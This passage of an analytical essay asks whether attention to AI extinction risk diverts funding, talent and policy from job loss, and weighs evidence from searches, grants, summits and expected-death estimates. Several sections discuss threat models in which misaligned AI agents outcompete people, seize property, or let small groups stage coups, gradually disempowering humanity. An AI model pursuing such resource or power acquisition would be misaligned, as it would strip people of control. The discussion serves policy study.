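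Participants rated the impact of existential harms about the same as that of immediate ones, while 80,000 Hours scores the two very differently. Participants may disagree with its method, but the scale also limited how large a difference they could record, since someone who gave mass unemployment an eight could give extinction at most a ten.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, discussed the study in 2025 and considered its main result obvious. He argued that learning about a new danger from AI doesn't usually make its other dangers seem less frightening, and if anything makes them seem more so. He also thought the experiments showed a clear increase in concern about immediate harms, but only the first experiment supports this once the p-values are adjusted. His general argument is plausible for public concern. He conceded that focus can be limited in politics, and that anyone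 dividing fixed resources has to choose.

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald used Google search data from January 2022 onward to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other AI topics. Grunewald works in AI governance and places himself closer to the people worried about extinction. Most of the effects were indistinguishable from zero. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and interest in copyright fell by 0.3.

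Grunewald called this weak evidence, since other events could have affected both sets of searches. He also didn't look at searches about job loss. Copyright is the closest of his topics to people's livelihoods, because artists and writers fear that AI trained on their work will replace them. It also has the clearest negative estimate. But searches about copyright were still well above their earlier level after existential risk became prominent, so any distraction was too weak to stop interest from growing.

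### Money and talent

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said in October 2023 that putting hypothetical existential harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention." Others worried about where talented students were going. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Washington Post* article on how elite universities such as Stanford "became fixated on the AI apocalypse." Critics in the article accused believers of obsessing over one catastrophe to the exclusion of many others.

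Grunewald checked grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two large funders of groups that work on present harms. In 2021, Ford gave Buolamwini's organization $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, a rise from about $114,000 a year to about $443,000. Ford also gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms but gave no timetable.

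These grants make it unlikely that the warnings of spring 2023 caused an immediate collapse in funding. Funding may still have fallen more slowly, because foundations often take months to decide on a grant. The groups might also have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction. The grants are weak evidence about support for work on job loss, since a group that fights biased algorithms may do nothing for people who lose their jobs to AI.

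Whether funding to prevent catastrophe comes at the expense of workers depends on what donors would otherwise have funded. A donor who gives to AI safety instead of buying malaria nets takes nothing from research on unemployment. But a funder that sets money aside for AI and excludes projects unrelated to catastrophe, as Coefficient Giving did in its governance call, has decided not to spend that money on jobs.

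80,000 Hours replies that there isn't always a big trade-off between preventing catastrophe and reducing current harms, because some research does both. Methods for making AI systems do what people want, or for finding out why the systems act as they do, could help prevent an AI takeover and stop current systems from discriminating against people or exploiting vulnerable users.

This is a good answer for bias but a weak one for job loss. An AI system that reliably does what its owner wants is a better replacement for an employee, so research on reliability could help prevent catastrophe while speeding up automation. Income support and retraining would help displaced workers but wouldn't make a powerful system easier to control.

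80,000 Hours also accepts that people have to choose which problem to work on. It says that lots of people should work on present dangers, but that time is limited and many should focus on the worst possibilities. When a reader who would have studied labor policy follows this advice and studies AI control instead, one fewer person works on job loss. The organization argues that the switch does more good, but that argument depends on ranking catastrophe above job loss. It is unclear how often people make this switch, because many of these readers might otherwise have gone into physics or finance.

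### Lawmakers' time

Days before the UK government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, more than 100 organizations and individuals wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling the summit "a missed opportunity." The TUC, the British trade union federation, helped coordinate the letter. The signatories complained that the agenda concentrated on remote existential risks, when for many people the danger was "about being fired from your job by algorithm." They also wrote that the government had marginalized the workers and communities most affected by AI, while the companies building the systems helped shape the rules.

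This is the critics' easiest claim to support with evidence, since a two-day summit has a fixed amount of time. Grunewald counted three of its four roundtables on risk as related to existential risk, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers had said they didn't mean to minimize other dangers, including "the potential for mass automation", but thought existing international processes and national policies could deal with those better. That is a sensible division of labor if governments do act on jobs at home, but otherwise it doesn't help workers.

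US policy that autumn fits the charge less well. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered job displacement as well as bias, fraud and privacy, and members of Congress had introduced a bipartisan bill on workers' rights in July. Grunewald took this as evidence that concern about extinction hadn't crowded out attention to present harms. But mentioning job displacement in an order takes little effort, and officials might still have done more about jobs if they had heard less about extinction.

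Some policymakers later gave extinction less attention. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords considered fears about human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from immediate issues. The Lords named cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation as near-term security risks. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* reports that policymakers also moved away from existential risk at the 2025 AI summit in Paris. Brookings approved of this for the time being because resources were limited. Workers gain from such a shift only if governments use the time to help them rather than to work on security or attract AI companies.

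Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent skeptic of AI hype, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about distraction and had realized this more than a year earlier. He no longer thought it happened in individuals' opinions or among the groups that lobby governments. He said that since Biden's order, people concerned with safety and people concerned with ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together. Mowshowitz thinks disputes over AI ethics have instead hurt efforts to prevent extinction by making "safety" an unwelcome word in the Trump administration.

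By 2026 some of the critics were working with the people they had criticized. In 2023 Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, had called extinction "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that was hijacking attention. Hardin reports that she later endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, had signed the 2023 letter to Sunak, and its Tech Institute also supported the declaration. But it attached a supplement insisting that work be "central to any policy debate around AI", and asked for stronger bargaining rights and worker-centered training, which the declaration's principles don't include.

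## Whether job loss is a separate problem or part of the catastrophe

Organizations that rank job loss below catastrophe mostly treat the two as separate problems. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, rejects this separation in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026).

Grace starts from a common argument for extinction risk. People will build AI that does everything better than they do, turn it into independent agents, and fail to give those agents the right goals. People will then struggle to get resources and use them for their own ends, because more capable agents with other aims will compete for the same resources.

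An AI that deliberately killed everyone would be an extreme case of this. Grace thinks that even without one, people would lose in more familiar ways. People now get what they want by earning wages, investing, forming alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics, and AI agents could outdo them at all of these. She accepts that losing wages alone would be a terrible upheaval but probably wouldn't lead to extinction. But she finds it implausible that people could be unemployable and still do well at political strategy and persuasion. She compares asking whether someone worries more about unemployment or extinction to asking whether drivers wear seatbelts to avoid going through the windscreen or to avoid dying.

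Grace allows two exceptions. AI that cared about people in the right way could cause unemployment without extinction, and a very capable AI could kill everyone before it caused unemployment. The second exception matters to anyone choosing what to work on, because if AI companies automate their own research before most other jobs, as Benjamin Todd expects, dangerous AI could arrive while most people are still employed.

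The evidence for Grace's premises is mixed. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. When asked about all human occupations, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording.

Whether AI agents will have the wrong goals is even more contested. One LessWrong reader, commenting on *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, wrote that whether to worry about extinction or more ordinary dangers depends on how hard it is to align AI, meaning to make it pursue the aims people intend. The reader's main ordinary worry was that a few developers would fully control superintelligent AI. If alignment is easy, AI could take everyone's job and still obey its owners. Most people would then lose their influence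 to other people, and job loss would be part of a different catastrophe from the one Grace describes.

Her argument also barely covers AI that replaces some workers but not others. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky doubts this stage would last long. He finds it odd to expect AI to outcompete low-skill workers completely but take decades longer to outcompete high-skill ones, and suspects that people who expect this assume the same things will be easy or hard for AI as for themselves.

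### How lost work could become lost power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without any AI rebelling. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because neither can function without people's work. If AI did the work, economies and governments would no longer depend on people's labor, and people would be less able to steer them.

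In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. People can buy things because someone pays them for their work. If AI did that work, the money would go elsewhere, and companies would have less reason to produce what people need. A company that kept people in charge might lose to faster rivals. Employers and students would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over, which would make people easier to replace.

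Governments rely on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If a government badly mistreats its population, people may revolt and soldiers may refuse to stop them, but replacing the soldiers with machines might remove the risk of refusal.

People could end up richer than today but with little say over what the economy produces or what governments do. In a worse version, AI operations would push up the price of land and energy until people couldn't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces how widespread use of AI could lead to this worse version through job loss. It recommends managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

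Kulveit and colleagues see a danger in relying on governments to meet those needs. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could eat, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, made a similar point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that people living on state payments can't strike as workers can. She also expects AI to let small groups do things that now require many willing helpers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Someone planning a coup also needs supporters, who may refuse, but with a large enough AI workforce they might not need them.

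The best evidence that governments neglect people they don't need comes from countries that depend on oil revenue. By Hadshar's rough figures, oil supplies about 30% of revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Of these, only Norway is a healthy democracy. It may have stayed one because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived, or because the government still needed its taxpayers. The first explanation gives existing democracies some hope, but the second is worrying because Hadshar expects almost all revenue to come from AI eventually. There are too few cases to tell which explanation is right, and the comparison with AI is imperfect because even oil states still need human police and officials.

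Qureshi, who conducted the interview, objected that rich democracies broadly look after the interests of retired and unemployed people and let them vote. Hadshar agreed that values matter but didn't want to rely on them. She said that most people don't live in democracies, and that beliefs could change quickly once AI produces much of what people read. She imagines the United States keeping elections, but with parties using biased AI to pick candidates who compete over the size of state payments, while a few rich people decide foreign policy and investment.

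Some steps from lost work to lost power therefore have much better support than others:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Economies and governments rely on people's work | Workers' stable share of US income; governments' need for taxpayers, officials and soldiers |
| Governments that need their people less serve them less | Oil states, with Norway as an exception |
| AI becomes able to do nearly all work | Forecasts that differ by decades |
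| Competition pushes companies and governments to hand decisions to AI | Early examples in trading and product recommendations; otherwise argument |
| People can't stop or reverse the change | Argument only |

### Whether people would resist

The last step in the argument is the weakest. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the danger worse, and imagine a society moving toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks people would interpret what was happening, organize and fight over it, so events could take a different course or reverse. He also thinks fear of advanced AI could cause major upheaval before the technology arrives.

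Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but argue that companies made rich by AI could spend their money on influencing governments and public opinion, which would protect their profits and pay for more influence. This could happen, but the companies might still lose. Resistance has a better chance early on, because workers can still strike. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect conflict but no reason to be confident that ordinary people would win.

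People may even gain bargaining power for a time. Hadshar agreed with Qureshi that manual work could become more valuable if AI automated office work first, giving people a chance to strengthen institutions before AI and robots took over manual work too. In *Gradual disempowerment*, 80,000 Hours says it feels "very uncertain" how likely disempowerment scenarios are, and that advanced AI might help people avoid them.

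### Whether unemployment is the real danger

Other people who worry about extinction deny that unemployment has much to do with it. They point out that retired people have no jobs and often live well, while a country where everyone works all day to avoid starving has no unemployment. On this view, poverty and powerlessness are what matter.

This is a good reason not to judge the danger by the unemployment rate. But retirement doesn't show what would happen if nobody's work were needed. Retired people live on savings and pensions in a society that still depends on workers, many of whom expect to retire themselves.

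Like Maxwell Tabarrok, the same critics argue that people could keep working even alongside AI that is better at everything. *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* uses hot dogs to illustrate why ordinary automation doesn't have to cause lasting unemployment. Suppose a hot dog takes two units of labor and a bun takes one, so 30 units make ten of each. If automation halves the labor needed for a hot dog, some workers can switch to buns, and the same 30 units will make 15 of each.

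The argument that people will still have work when AI outperforms them rests on comparative advantage, which means each worker does the job that requires giving up the least other work. Suppose that in an hour an AI worker can write ten reports or cook ten meals, while a person can write one report or cook five meals. For each meal cooked, the AI gives up one report, while the person gives up only a fifth of a report. The person can cook five meals and trade them for three reports, instead of writing one. The AI's owner also gains, because using the AI to cook those meals would have meant giving up five reports.

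The example shows why both sides gain from trade, but those gains don't guarantee the person a living wage. The AI could cook the five meals in half an hour, so its owner won't pay the person more for them than the cost of half an hour of AI time. If an hour of AI time costs $60, the person can earn up to $30 an hour. If cheap copies bring that cost down to $1, the person can earn at most 50 cents an hour.

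Qureshi's objection about cheap copies therefore applies to wages as well as jobs. Chips and electricity could keep AI labor expensive for a while, and some customers may always prefer a human nurse or musician. But the theory alone doesn't show that either would keep most people's wages above what they need to live.

The critics reply that people with land or other property could live on that instead of wages, perhaps using cheap AI to make what they need. They see the real danger as AI taking the property once it was strong enough, because taking it would be easier than buying it. They think this is no more an unemployment problem than a war is, even though nobody would need to fight an enemy who was willing to trade.

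They are probably right about a sudden AI takeover, which doesn't require anyone to lose a job first. Their argument is less convincing for a gradual loss of power. Property is worth something only while police and courts protect it, and governments may have less reason to protect people whose work they no longer need. Many people also own too little to live on.

### Whether job loss could kill more people

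Some effective altruists accept that job loss and extinction are separate problems but want job loss to get at least as much attention because it is more likely. In one version of their argument, the chance that AI will cause sustained unemployment of 20% or more within 20 years is 30–50%, the chance of a disaster that kills hundreds of thousands or millions is about a tenth of that, and the chance of extinction is about a hundredth of that.

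The case relies on research by Harvey Brenner, who told a US congressional hearing in 1979 that each percentage-point rise in unemployment increased deaths by about 2%. If each point causes 40,000 extra American deaths a year, a 20-point rise would kill 800,000 people a year. Its advocates compare a 50% chance of 50 million deaths from unemployment with a 0.5% chance of five billion deaths from an AI disaster.

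Job loss and extinction both come to 25 million expected deaths, so they tie. If extinction is a hundredth as likely as mass unemployment, its probability is 0.3–0.5%, or 24–40 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. These figures don't put job loss ahead either.

The 2022 forecasting tournament provides a rough outside check over a similar period. The AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 1.1%, which implies 88 million expected deaths, over three times the figure for unemployment. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.03% implies 2.4 million, about a tenth of the unemployment figure.

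The death toll from unemployment is the least reliable number. US unemployment rose from about 5% in late 2007 to about 10% in late 2009. Brenner's rule implies that deaths should have risen by about a tenth over the next few years, but the age-adjusted death rate kept falling. People can also lose their jobs because they are ill, which makes unemployment look deadlier than it is. If mass unemployment killed five million people instead of 50 million, a 50% chance of it would mean 2.5 million expected deaths, about the same as the superforecasters' figure for extinction.

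The same advocates argue more convincingly that a deep depression could leave governments poor, unstable and distracted when they most needed to respond to dangerous AI. Job loss would then make catastrophe more likely, even if the two remained separate problems. The advocates don't estimate how much more likely, so it is hard to say how much higher job loss should rank.

### Temporary job loss and permanent loss of bargaining power

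If people can still vote, strike and replace their governments, income support could sustain them through even a long period of unemployment. In the earlier calculation, the loss from temporary mass unemployment was 1 billion life-years, which is less than the expected loss from extinction under most of the forecasts.

The ranking changes if people permanently lose the ability to make companies and governments share what AI produces. Suppose this made the remaining 40 years of eight billion people's lives 20% worse, the same reduction the earlier calculation assumed for unemployment. The loss would be 64 billion life-years. A 1.6% chance of this would be about as bad as the whole temporary loss, and no one knows whether the real chance is higher or lower. Longtermists would give it far more weight, since later generations would be powerless too.

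Permanent loss of bargaining power may also be more neglected. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration, far fewer than work on AI safety as a whole. It also says it is hard to tell how solvable the problem is, because so few people have tried to solve it.

A funder could therefore reasonably rank retraining below research on controlling AI, but rank protecting people's bargaining power as high as that research. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight, and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. People who couldn't earn a living would still need income support, but it wouldn't give them a way to object if a government cut their payments. Such protections will probably be easier to win while employers and governments still need people's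 work.
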